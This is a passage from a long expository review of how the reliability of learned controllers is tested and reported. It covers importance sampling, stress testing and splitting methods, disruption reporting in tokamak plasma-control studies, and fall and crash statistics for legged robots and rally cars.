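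The square root gives the lowest variance if the predictions are exact. It is a compromise between running only the cases most likely to fail and covering the rest. Errors in f make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, as long as f is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

The earlier figures for finding a humanoid's fall, 33 episodes compared with 110,000, come from step 3. Ordinary testing of the humanoid took 77 hours on average to find a failure, while the guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In a driving simulator, the guided search reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a failure from 1,000 to five.

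Estimating the failure rate takes more episodes than finding one failure, because the test has to cover every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the guided method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes, while ordinary testing needed 510,000, or 34 times as many. For driving, the guided method needed 750 and ordinary testing needed 11,000, or 14 times as many. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding one failure.

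The same paper compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved during training. By the end of ordinary testing, 36 of them had never failed, so a tester would have had to pick one of those at random. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as that random pick.

If the finished controller fails in ways that its earlier versions did not, the predictor may steer the test away from these failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest running ordinary and guided tests side by side, and using the ordinary estimate if the ordinary tests find several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as ordinary tests alone. A successor, *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), instead trains its predictor on a stand-in agent and corrects it as results from the real agent come in.

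### Disturbances at every step

Besides the starting condition, gusts, sensor errors and pushes can also cause failures. They can arrive at every time step, so the number of possible sequences is enormous. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a network to choose the disturbance at each step from the current state. Training repeatedly shifts the network toward disturbances that are both fairly likely and close to causing a failure. Each step has a ratio, the disturbance's ordinary probability divided by its probability under the network, and the episode's weight is the product of these ratios.

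They tested it on a simulated pendulum, a car at a crosswalk and two aircraft systems, with failure rates of 2 to 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 episodes per estimate, the average error was 6 to 18%, compared with 28 to 81% for ordinary sampling. The cross-entropy method, an alternative, found only one of the two directions in which the pendulum can fall and underestimated its failure rate by about half.

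*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. The test used a learned risk score to make dangerous bumps and dips in the ground more frequent. The original controller's failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000, so 120,000 ordinary episodes would have contained about 43 failures. The weighted test contained at least 681.

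He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials with a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The weights were so unequal that the effective sample size was only 12.4. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2 to 16.7%) with the original controller to 3.7% (1.3 to 6.6%) with the improved one. They calculated these intervals by resampling the same 50 trials, so the intervals cannot account for a kind of failure that never occurred in them.

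Weighted results also need a different confidence bound. Clopper–Pearson assumes that every episode counts as 0 or 1, whereas a weighted failure can count as 0.04 or 1.96. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement from an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance V as well as the largest possible weight W:

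upper bound = weighted failure rate + √(2V ln(2/δ) / N) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

They draw a fixed share of the episodes from ordinary conditions to keep W small. If that share is 85%, no weight can exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

The gain from weighting episodes depends on how well the tester has located the failures. For a simulated quadrotor with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million weighted episodes gave a bound of 1.38%, and a million ordinary ones gave 1.43%. The learned danger region had missed some failures. If the simulator is slow, a tester can train a faster approximation and use it to choose which cases to run in the full simulator, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026).

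### The most likely failure

An engineer who wants to fix a controller may care more about how it fails than how often. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. At each step, an adversary picks a disturbance, and the simulator advances and checks whether the controller has failed. The adversary gets more reward for causing a failure and for picking probable disturbances.

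Suppose gusts follow a bell curve, and a robot falls after either ten gusts of one standard deviation in a row or a single gust of five. The probability density of a sequence of gusts is proportional to exp(−½ × the sum of their squares). The sum is 10 for the run of ten and 25 for the single gust, so the run is about 1,800 times as likely, and the adversary should choose it. An adversary rewarded only for causing a fall might choose the single gust, which an operator could reasonably dismiss.

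Early work applied the method to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. The method's main drawback, as Delecki and colleagues point out, is that its searches tend to settle on one failure and leave the others unexplored. They also give no failure rate, so their results cannot be plotted on a robustness curve.

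### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Splitting does estimate a rate. A robot that falls first has to tilt a little, then further, and each stage is much more common than the fall itself:

1. Choose levels that lead to failure, such as tilts of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, followed by a fall.
2. Run ordinary episodes and save the simulator's state whenever one reaches the first level.
3. Restart many copies from the saved states with fresh random disturbances, and record the share that reach the next level.
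4. Repeat up to the last level and multiply the shares.

If each of the four shares is 10%, the failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, the same as B's at the training mass. With 1,000 runs per stage, about 100 runs pass each level, and the final estimate has a relative error of about 19% if the stages are independent. Ordinary testing would need about 280,000 episodes for the same precision, while this method uses 4,000 shorter runs.

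The saved states can also help compare controllers. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, a paper on communication networks, runs each candidate from the same near-critical states and compares their chances of failure. For a robot, this would show whether one controller recovers better from a 20-degree tilt. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) explains that the levels have to be the same for every controller because they define the steps into which the failure is divided.

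*A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026) combines a related technique with models of increasing accuracy. The method estimates the failure rate with a coarse model, then adds corrections from finer ones. For these corrections, it samples only cases close enough to the failure threshold for two models to give different results.

Splitting needs a measure of how close the system is to failure, and a poor measure can cause testers to miss failures. For example, a robot whose leg snaps may fall without passing through the chosen tilts in the expected way. The method also works only in simulation, because a tester cannot save the state of a real falling robot and restart it from there repeatedly.

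### Failures that the simulator does not contain

All of these methods estimate the simulator's failure rate, however precise the result. Importance sampling can make a rare event 1,000 times as frequent, but only if the simulator can produce it. If the simulator doesn't model loose cables, neither an adversary nor reweighting will find a fall caused by one.

The estimated failure rate also depends on the probabilities assigned to the disturbances. Delecki and colleagues note that engineers usually set these from real-world data or expert judgment. If strong gusts are three times as common as the model assumes, the estimate can be far too low even though the simulator includes every relevant failure. Similarly, He and colleagues warn that the set of scenarios they sample from may not match the conditions a physical robot will meet.

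*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones to calculate a confidence interval for a robot's average real-world performance. This can make better use of the real trials when the simulator predicts their outcomes well. But simulated trials can't reveal a failure that happens only on the real machine. If such a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, a tester still needs 2,995 real trials for a 95% chance of seeing it.

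## What do published tests of learned plasma controllers report?

Published tests of learned plasma controllers mostly report how closely the plasma followed its targets. The four recent hardware studies discussed below all report or plot tracking errors, but none reports the number of disruptions under the learned controller. Several simulated tests come closer to a disruption count, because they record whether and when the controller lost the plasma.

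### Disruptions and vertical displacement events

In a disruption, the plasma suddenly collapses and releases its heat onto the wall. Its decaying current induces currents in the surrounding metal, so the magnetic field exerts large forces on that metal.

Many disruptions begin with a vertical displacement event, in which the plasma drifts up or down until it hits the wall. Tokamaks usually stretch the plasma vertically to improve confinement, but this makes any small vertical displacement grow exponentially without feedback. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 1.5 ms in a simulation of a plasma like that of MAST-U, a British tokamak. At that rate, a plasma 5 mm off centre is 50 mm off centre 5 ms later, so a controller that acts every 0.5 ms has about ten steps to stop it.

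Disruption rates differ widely between machines. On EXL-50U, a compact tokamak operated by the Chinese company ENN, Xing and colleagues count 95 disruptions in 251 recent discharges, or 38%. Vertical displacement caused 77% of the disruptions, radiation 13% and locked modes (magnetic disturbances that have stopped rotating) 5%. So about 29% of all discharges ended with a vertical displacement event.

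JET, a much larger European tokamak, had far lower disruption rates. Xing and colleagues cite a survey by de Vries and colleagues (2011) of 2,309 JET disruptions over a decade in which better discharge designs cut the rate from about 15% to below 4%. They also cite a database of 4,854 JET disruptions, about 41% of which developed the lopsided plasma currents associated with vertical displacement.

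These rates can't be used to rank the machines' control systems, because the EXL-50U discharges included experiments with proton–boron fuel and with high-performance plasmas, which probably made disruptions more common. But the 38% rate is a useful baseline for EXL-50U under its existing PID controller, which calculates its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

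### Accuracy inside a chosen window

Reinforcement learning reached tokamak hardware in 2022, when Degrave and colleagues used it to control the plasma's position, current and shape on TCV, the Swiss tokamak. Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) describe later work in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*. Tracey and colleagues (2024) extended Degrave's work on tracking, while Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to keep the plasma pressure high without setting off tearing instabilities, which can lead to disruptions. The 2025 ramp-down study at TCV, which set limits on four plasma quantities, also aimed to avoid disruptions. The more recent hardware tests mostly measure tracking.

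Xing and colleagues tested their learned vertical-position controller on more than ten EXL-50U discharges. A PID controller ran the first part of each discharge, and the learned controller then took over for a set window. They report stable control inside these windows and give detailed results for seven discharges, comparing the last 100 ms under PID with the first 100 ms under the learned controller. The mean error was typically 1–5 mm for both, and the learned controller used less coil voltage in all seven.

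The comparison stops just before conditions became harder. In the one learned-control discharge that Xing and colleagues plot over time, the learned controller kept control for another 100 ms while the plasma current ramped down. The plasma drifted away from the midplane and its oscillations grew. It also moved a long way vertically after the window ended, which they exclude from their claim of stable control. They attribute the deterioration to a mismatch between the plasma and their model, but they do not state how many of the discharges disrupted, inside the windows or afterwards. This omission is significant because the controller is meant to prevent the most common cause of disruptions on this machine.

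Even if no disruptions occurred inside the windows, that would be weak evidence that the controller is better than the existing one. If a plasma normally lasts 800 ms and the risk of a disruption is constant throughout, a rate of 38% per discharge implies a risk of about 6% in each 100 ms window. A controller no better than the existing one would then get through ten windows without a disruption about 55% of the time. Ten complete discharges without a disruption would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that at a 38% disruption rate is below 1%.

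Xing and colleagues also report peak errors from their simulations. They used models of four discharges to test a version of the controller that corrects for persistent offsets. On two of these, its time-weighted errors were similar (2.65 and 2.93, in units of 10⁻⁵ m·s²), but its peak errors were 6 mm and 48 mm. The peaks probably come from the starting offset, which barely affects the time-weighted error because early errors are given the least weight.

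A similar difference appeared on the real machine in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026). Their learned controller regulates the plasma current and radial position, while a fast PID loop handles the vertical position. They ran more than ten discharges and compared one of them with a discharge under PID control:

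| Error over 300 ms | PID | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma current, mean | 5.8 kA | 5.9 kA |
| Plasma current, largest | 19.4 kA | 32.1 kA |
| Radial position, mean | 16 mm | 5 mm |
| Radial position, largest | 28 mm | 17 mm |

The two controllers held the plasma current equally well by mean error, but the learned controller's largest error was about 65% larger. The learned controller held the radial position better on both measures. Each controller was tested on only one discharge, so these differences could be due to chance.

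Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that their controller could not fully sustain diverted plasmas. They trained it for plasmas that touch a limiter, a solid surface that sets the plasma's edge, and their training model did not include changes in the plasma's shape. They do not report how many diverted discharges they tried or how those ended. An operator would need this information before using the controller outside its training conditions.

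### Tests on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested learned shape controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They published histograms of the errors, which show more than a mean does. Over 11 discharges, one controller usually kept the plasma boundary within an average of 1.2 cm of its target. The vertical error at the X-point, where the boundary crosses itself, was about 4 cm.

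The histograms cover only the last 100 ms of control in each discharge, because Subbotin and colleagues wanted to exclude transients. They plot some transients separately, including heating changes and fuel pellet injections. Excluding transients from the histograms is reasonable for measuring steady accuracy, but a controller may be most likely to lose the plasma during a transient.

They also plot something close to a robustness curve from a real machine, showing shape and position errors against the plasma's normalised pressure, which they varied by adjusting the heating power. The errors of their 2024 controllers grew with pressure, while those of their 2025 controllers stayed about the same over the range tested. The 2024 controllers had trained mainly on plasmas without additional heating, so the scan tested them outside their usual conditions.

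In one of the 2024 discharges, the controller kept the plasma's centre on target for three seconds, despite more heating than in its reference discharge. But the plasma expanded, and its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. This loss of safety margin would show in a plot of the smallest gap to the wall but not in the error in the centre's position.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) provides even less evidence. Sonker and colleagues trained a controller on records of about 18,000 DIII-D discharges to adjust how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its centre. They show one real discharge, in which the controller responded sensibly to changes in the target but left a steady offset. Late in the discharge, the rotation near the core jumped, then returned towards its target without help from the controller.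 The researchers looked for instabilities that could have caused the jump and found no clear evidence of any. We cannot tell from one discharge how often such jumps occur or whether they are dangerous.

### Hitting the target in simulation

Researchers can run many more tests in a simulator, where losing the plasma does no damage. Choi and colleagues tested one trained controller on 100 pairs of targets for stored energy and safety factor, with one simulated episode per pair. All 100 episodes ran to the end, and 85 finished with both quantities within 5% of their targets. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight because it squares them before averaging, was 3.17%.

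If the target pairs are random draws from the conditions of interest, the 95% upper confidence bounds are 22% for the probability of missing the tolerance and 3.0% for the probability of losing the plasma. Both bounds apply only to this controller and simulator, because Choi and colleagues report a single training run.

Misses were more common at high stored energy, where the plasma current and heating power had usually reached their limits. The overall miss rate of 15% is therefore too low for an operator who plans to run there and too high for one who stays at lower energies, so a map of the misses over the target range would be more useful. The 5% test also averages over the last ten seconds, so a plasma that swings above and below its target could pass.

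Choi and colleagues then changed the heat-transport model, the plasma density and other conditions without retraining the controller. The root-mean-square error was 5.30% on one altered plasma and 4.25% on the other. The targets differed between the plasmas, so these figures do not measure the effect of the changes exactly. The paper also plots the error for every target, so readers can find the targets with the largest errors.

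Another of their tests shows that the choice of measured quantity can matter as much as the choice of statistic. To check that the controller uses feedback, they added a constant error to the stored-energy reading. When the reading was 50 megajoules too low, the controller brought it to within 2 megajoules of the 270-megajoule target, so the true stored energy was about 318 megajoules, or 18% above the target. The controller responded correctly to the false reading, but a robustness plot based on sensor readings would show almost no loss of performance, even if the true energy had passed a safety limit.

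### Equal completion rates, different failures

Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *From Forecasting to Feedback* how long each controller lasted as well as whether it finished the episode. They trained controllers in fast, learned approximations of a physics simulator for EXL-50U, then tested them in the simulator itself. They ran each controller under six conditions, pairing each of three target currents with normal and altered physics. A complete episode lasted 400 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

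Three controllers completed five of the six conditions. They differed in the data behind their training simulators:

| What varied in the training data | Completed | Average share of the episode reached | Share reached in the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma physics | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Target current | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% |
| Both | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% |

The three controllers have the same completion rate, although one lost the plasma near the end and another before the halfway point. The average share reached shows less of this difference because it combines the failed episode with five complete ones. The controllers differ most in the worst condition, but each figure in that column comes from a single episode. If the six conditions were random draws, one failure in six would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 58%.

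The controller that failed earliest came from the learned simulator that made the most accurate predictions across conditions. So accurate prediction of recorded behavior did not guarantee the best control, although one failure per controller is too little to establish a trend. Shi and colleagues also show a trace from an earlier real discharge that drifted after a learned controller took over from PID. Such examples are useful because they show failures that a report of successful windows would leave out.

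Adding random noise to the actions during training made the controllers less robust here, although it is a common way to make them more robust. Across four training simulators and six conditions, controllers trained without noise completed 19 of 24 episodes, and those trained with it completed five. Every episode that failed without training noise also failed with it. Each setting had only one trained controller, so a different noise level or another training run might give a different result.

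Shi and colleagues calculate tracking errors only from completed episodes and state how many there were. The count matters for the fourth controller, which had the lowest error in the plasma's elongation (the ratio of its height to its width) but completed only four of the six conditions.

### Surviving longer but failing more often

Li and colleagues found a similar conflict when they tested their research system, Praxist. Its AI agents designed a conventional feedback law for a simulated tokamak, so the controller is not a reinforcement-learning policy. The test had 15 episodes of 100 steps, each lasting 50 ms, and compared the new controller with one modelled on the MAST-U control system and with a preset voltage schedule that used no feedback.

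The errors in the table are 95th percentiles, which only 5% of the time steps exceed. The last column counts only the steps before the preset schedule lost the plasma in the same scenario with the same random start:

| Controller | Steps survived, of 1,500 | Episodes completed, of 15 | Error, all steps | Error, common steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset schedule | 1,039 | 4 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| Modelled on MAST-U | 1,222 | 11 | 4.42 | 2.99 |
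| Praxist | 1,264 | 10 | 4.65 | 2.86 |

Praxist's controller survived more steps in total than the MAST-U-style controller but lost the plasma in five episodes rather than four. The totals imply that its failures came after an average of 53 steps, compared with about 31 for the MAST-U-style controller. Later failures may be less harmful if they give a protection system time to act. If every loss of plasma does the same damage, the number of failures matters more, but 15 episodes are far too few to distinguish four failures from five.

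The two error columns also rank the feedback controllers differently. The error over all steps penalises controllers for surviving longer, as it did for the humanoid robots that copied recorded motions. Li and colleagues correct for this by comparing the controllers over the same steps, but this discards the late steps, where the two feedback controllers differ most. They report both errors, which is better than choosing one.

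None of the three controllers met the benchmark's standard for acceptable control. Both feedback controllers received the true plasma state from the simulator instead of noisy sensor readings, so their survival on a real machine could be much worse.

### Why a small standard error does not mean consistent control

RL4F, a benchmark by Bao and colleagues, compares twelve learning methods for controlling DIII-D plasma profiles. The tests use a simulator learned from past discharges. Each method is run on 300 test discharges with ten random seeds per discharge, for a total of 3,000 runs. For rotation near the plasma's core, the RAMBO method has a mean error of 17.22 with a standard error of 0.280. Bao and colleagues interpret their small standard errors as a sign that performance is consistent across discharges.

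That conclusion does not follow, because adding runs shrinks a standard error however much the runs vary. With 3,000 runs, the spread between them is

standard deviation = 0.280 × √3,000 ≈ 15.3

The spread is almost as large as the mean. Tracking errors cannot be negative, so a spread this wide implies that some runs were much worse than average. For example, the published figures would be the same if 90% of runs had an error of 12 and 10% had an error of 63.

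It is not entirely clear how many runs the standard error is based on. According to the text, it covers all runs, but the table captions refer to test shots. If the calculation used 300 averages, one per test shot, their standard deviation would be about 4.8, and the averaging would already have removed the differences between seeds.

The results for the whole rotation profile suggest that the larger figure is right. RAMBO's average error over 33 distances from the plasma's centre is 8.03, with a standard error of 0.029. A rough reconstruction of that standard error from the six distances in the table gives about 0.030 if the calculation pooled 33 × 3,000 separate values, and about 0.049 if it pooled 33 × 300. Errors at neighbouring points in the same plasma are not independent, so the true uncertainty in the profile average could be several times larger than 0.029. RAMBO's lead of 0.06 over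 the next method, COMBO, is too small to trust without a discharge-by-discharge comparison.

The rankings also changed between test conditions. In the earlier simulated tests by Sonker and colleagues, MOPO ranked 12th of 13 methods at controlling rotation, and MOBILE ranked third. In RL4F, MOPO ranked third of 12 and MOBILE ranked last. The studies used different training data, and the earlier one tested only three discharges. Both reported small standard errors, but these don't measure how much the rankings could change between studies.

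The RL4F simulator is also poorly suited to studying disruptions. Bao and colleagues built their training and test sets from the steady phase of each discharge and removed outliers. During testing, the simulator averages the predictions of 25 neural networks to advance the plasma, which removes much of the random variation before the error calculation. These choices are reasonable for comparing tracking accuracy, but even a 99th percentile from these tests would provide little information about the risk of losing a real plasma.

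### Is it fair to expect disruption counts?

The researchers could reply that machine time is scarce and that their experiments were meant to show feasibility. Sonker and colleagues call direct testing on the tokamak prohibitively expensive, and Subbotin and colleagues used the ends of discharges to avoid affecting other experiments. The Xing and Guo teams both present their results as demonstrations of feasibility. A team with only a few discharges cannot measure how often a rare failure occurs, and it would be unfair to dismiss the first test of a new controller for that reason.

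Reporting the outcome of every discharge takes no extra machine time. A paper can list how many discharges the team attempted, how many disrupted during or after learned control, and how large the worst excursion was. The EXL-50U team already had disruption records for 251 other discharges.

Measuring the disruption rate is also more practical on a machine where disruptions are common. Suppose a learned controller ran complete EXL-50U discharges and halved the disruption rate from 38% to 19%. In 40 discharges, it would have about a 78% chance of nine or fewer disruptions, which would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 38%. The discharges would need to be similar to those behind the original 38%. Showing an improvement would be much harder at JET's lower rate, because it takes 74 discharges without a disruption to show with the same confidence that the rate is below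 4%.

If a backup rescues a discharge, the discharge counts as a success for the whole system in a disruption count, even though the learned controller failed. Researchers who test with such protection therefore need to count the backup's interventions separately from disruptions. Guo and colleagues state that their learned controller needs a PID fallback and an interlock because it has no hard guarantee of staying within the machine's limits. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) describe a system at TCV in which the neural network proposes coil currents and conventional controllers carry them out while enforcing operating limits.

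## What do tests on walking and driving robots show about falls and crashes?

Robots fail often enough in tests to show whether the choice of metric changes how a controller is judged. A four-legged robot that falls on turf can usually get up and continue, so a team can run dozens of trials and record how each one ended. In some of these tests, controllers trained to avoid bad episodes also had the best average reward, but in others the controller that fell least received the lowest reward.

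### A quadruped trained for its worst episodes

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained simulated four-legged robots to follow speed commands on flat ground. Their method maximizes average return while requiring CVaR, the average return of the worst fraction α of episodes, to stay above a minimum. This minimum follows the α-quantile of the robot's recent returns. CVaR can never exceed that quantile, so it rarely stays above the minimum for long, and training continues to aim to raise returns in the worst episodes.

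They trained controllers at five levels of α (5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%) and a baseline with PPO, which maximizes only the average. Each level had ten training seeds. They then ran every controller in 1,000 parallel simulations of each of eight unfamiliar settings:

| Setting | Change | Highest return |
|---|---|---|
| Brownian | Drifting error in the speed reading | α = 5%, nearly twice PPO |
| Delay | Joint commands arrive 0.05 s late | α = 5%, nearly twice PPO |
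| Rough | Height differences of up to 10 cm | Small α |
| Push | A random shove every 5 s | Small α |
| Friction | Friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | α = 25% |
| Jitter | Old sensor readings replace new ones 60% of the time | α = 25% |
| Gain | Joint stiffness varies more widely than in training | PPO |
| Incline | A 20-degree slope | PPO |

In the first four settings, smaller α gave both a higher mean and a higher CVaR, so plotting average return would have led to the same choice as plotting the tail. The mixture formula predicts this when a perturbation makes bad episodes common, because they then lower the mean as well. The abstract's claim of nearly twice the mean and tail performance holds in two of the eight settings.

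Zeng and Dixit then tested three of the controllers on a real robot, the Unitree Go2, with 15 runs per controller on each surface. The "grass" was turf with soft 11 cm cones hidden underneath, and a run succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. Each cell gives the success rate and the reward per second:

| Controller | Flat | Ramp | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 5% | 100% / 1.05 | 55% / 0.95 | 85% / 1.01 |
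| α = 25% | 100% / 1.31 | 70% / 1.32 | 60% / 1.14 |
| PPO | 100% / 1.35 | 30% / 1.18 | 55% / 1.09 |

On the ramp, the α = 25% controller had both the highest success rate and the highest reward. On grass, the controller with the highest success rate had the lowest reward. PPO had the highest return on the simulated slope but the lowest success rate on the real ramp, so the simulated returns were a poor guide to success there.

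The samples are small, so 15 runs without a failure on flat ground rule out only failure rates above 18%. Most of the other percentages are not possible with 15 runs, so they are presumably rounded. If the controller with α = 5% succeeded in 13 runs on grass and PPO succeeded in eight, equally reliable controllers would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 5% of the time.

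The controllers also failed in different ways. On the ramp, the α = 5% controller took short steps and could not climb in 30% of runs, which made up most of its failures. When the α = 25% controller failed, it mostly drifted off the side, while PPO tended to lose its balance. An operator worried about damage might therefore prefer α = 5% on the ramp, even though α = 25% completed more runs.

### A selector that dropped the safest controller

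Zeng and Dixit also had a program choose among the three controllers while the robot walked. The program, a multi-armed bandit, tries each controller for short stretches and increasingly uses the one that earns the most reward. Within about two minutes it settled on PPO on the flat and α = 25% on the ramp, both sensible choices.

On grass, the selector stopped using the α = 5% controller and chose the α = 25% controller 53% of the time and PPO 47% of the time. At the published success rates, that mixture would fail in about 42% of runs, compared with 15% for the α = 5% controller. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their selector does not account for risk or favour safer controllers with lower rewards.

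The problem may be less averaging itself than the program's use of reward per second, which does not count the reward a robot loses by falling early. On grass, the three controllers stayed up for an average of 77, 59 and 64 seconds, in the order of the table. Multiplying these times by the reward rates gives roughly 78, 67 and 70 points per run, which puts α = 5% first. This calculation is crude because it multiplies averages instead of averaging the total reward from each run, but it suggests that mean return over whole runs would have agreed with the success rate here.

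### A car that learned to expect rare crashes

A year earlier, *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used CVaR to train a tenth-scale rally car directly on a real off-road course. A car trained this way crashes while it learns, and *RACER* aimed to reduce those crashes.

Most such methods train a network, called a critic, to predict the average return that will follow an action. RACER's critic predicts the whole distribution of returns, so it can represent a small chance of a rollover as a separate bump at the low end. RACER also trains several critics independently. Their predictions tend to differ more in situations that are less familiar to the car, so the size of the difference measures the program's uncertainty from lack of experience.

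Suppose four of five critics predict a certain return of 1,000 for taking a bend fast, while the fifth predicts a 50% chance of a rollover that returns 100. Pooling the five predictions gives a 10% chance of a rollover. The mean is 910, but the average of the worst 10% (the CVaR) is 100, and a controller trained on that average slows down. (Stachowicz and Levine write this level as α = 0.9, because their α runs in the opposite direction.) Stachowicz and Levine show a simulated rollover in which only one critic's predictions reflected the danger, and the mean stayed high while CVaR dropped sharply.

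The third component is an adjustable speed limit. It starts low and rises only as the critics become confident that driving faster is safe.

The table shows rollovers and final speeds in simulation, averaged over five training seeds of 250,000 time steps. The SAC algorithm takes no account of tail risk:

| Training method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed, m/s | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed, m/s |
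|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.9 | 363 | 4.2 |
| SAC with a limit on failures | 273 | 5.9 | 315 | 4.2 |
| SAC with a filter for unsafe actions | 245 | 5.9 | 265 | 4.0 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.8 | 100 | 4.6 |
| RACER without the uncertainty estimate | 122 | 6.1 | 165 | 4.6 |
| RACER without the speed limit | 108 | 6.9 | 152 | 4.7 |

RACER had the fewest rollovers and, despite its caution, was faster than the three SAC methods. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that the critic predicts ordinary driving better when its data contains fewer crashes. Final speed alone doesn't show RACER's advantage over the version without a speed limit, which was slightly faster but rolled over about 50% more often.

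On the real car, RACER had two failures during training and SAC had four. Two of SAC's failures happened above 2 m/s, and none of RACER's did. RACER's final lap time was also shorter, at 5.2 seconds against 5.9. The failure counts are too low to prove much, because if each of the six failures were equally likely to come from either method, RACER would have two or fewer about a third of the time. Because the counts come from training, they are not failure rates of the finished controllers.

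### Three failure rates from the same kicks

Hardware tests of finished controllers have become more common with humanoid robots. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoco*, trained a single controller to walk, run and get up after a fall, and tested it on the Tiangong 3.0, a humanoid 1.70 m tall that weighs 64.5 kg. They kicked it 68 times and published the outcome of every kick:

| Outcome | Standing | Walking | Running | Total |
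|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| Fell and recovered | 34 | 1 | 3 | 38 |
| Hardware protection stopped the test | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| All kicks | 47 | 10 | 11 | 68 |

The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. If any fall counts, the standing robot failed after at least 34 of 47 kicks, or 72%. If only falls from which the active controller could not recover count, the robot never failed in 38 falls, which gives an upper bound of 7.6% at 95% confidence. If a failure is any test that hardware protection cut short, the robot failed after nine of 68 kicks, or 13%, with an upper bound of 22%. Nobody measured the force of the kicks, so these bounds apply only to similar kicks.

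In their simulations, the average speed error and the failure rate favored different versions of the method. A version trained on task rewards alone, without examples of human motion, followed speed commands most accurately, with an error of 0.07 m/s compared with 0.13 m/s for the full method. But it failed to get up in all 1,250 attempts, while the full method succeeded in 97%. The error was measured during undisturbed walking in which the robot stayed upright, so it did not include what happened after a fall. Each version was trained only once, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to the random seed.

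Average speed was similarly uninformative in *RAIWAY* (2026), a study of a two-legged robot on wheels. On stairs 14 cm high, the robot completed 11 round trips in a row, at an average climbing speed of 0.28 m/s. On stairs 15 cm high, it succeeded in three of ten trials, averaging 0.42 m/s in those three. A plot of speed in successful trials would rise between the two heights, while the failure rate went from 0 to 70%. The difference in reliability is probably real despite the small number of trials, because the upper bound on the failure rate is 24% for the 14 cm stairs and the equivalent lower bound is 39% for the 15 cm stairs.

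### The hardest push survived

Push tests often report the strongest push a robot survived. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes more than 300 pushes to a small two-legged robot called Bolt and plots the largest impulse it withstood from each direction. The robot handled pushes to its back and sides better than pushes to its front.

Such a plot shows the best result in each direction, so more pushes can only improve it, whereas more pushes can only worsen a worst-case result. A robot could survive one hard push and still fall after half of the gentler ones. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024) describes tests that pushed a simulated walker, and warns that there is no simple monotonic relation between the size of a disturbance and the risk of falling.

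A failure-rate curve avoids this problem. In *RecoverFormer* (2026), a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid received pushes of 50 to 300 newtons, with 200 episodes at each force. It recovered every time at forces up to 100 newtons and in more than 68% of episodes at 250 to 300 newtons. For each force with no failures in 200 episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.5%.

The same curve would be harder to produce on a real robot because pushes by hand vary. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023) criticised the usual methods as neither rigorous nor repeatable and proposed using a machine to strike the robot. The unmeasured kicks in the 2026 humanoid test suggest the problem persists.

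### Hours between falls

For a robot that walks all day, the time between falls is more useful than a failure rate per episode. If falls come at a constant average rate and M is the mean time between them, the chance of walking for a time T without one is

exp(−T/M)

Setting this to 5% gives a version of the rule of three for time. If a test of length T has no falls, then M is at least about T/3, with 95% confidence.

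By this rule, many demonstrations establish very little. The Tiangong robot walked outdoors for about ten minutes in total without falling, which shows only that M is at least 3.3 minutes. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid walked over several staircases and flat surfaces for four minutes, which gives a lower bound of 80 seconds. Both bounds also assume that nobody picked the run because it went well.

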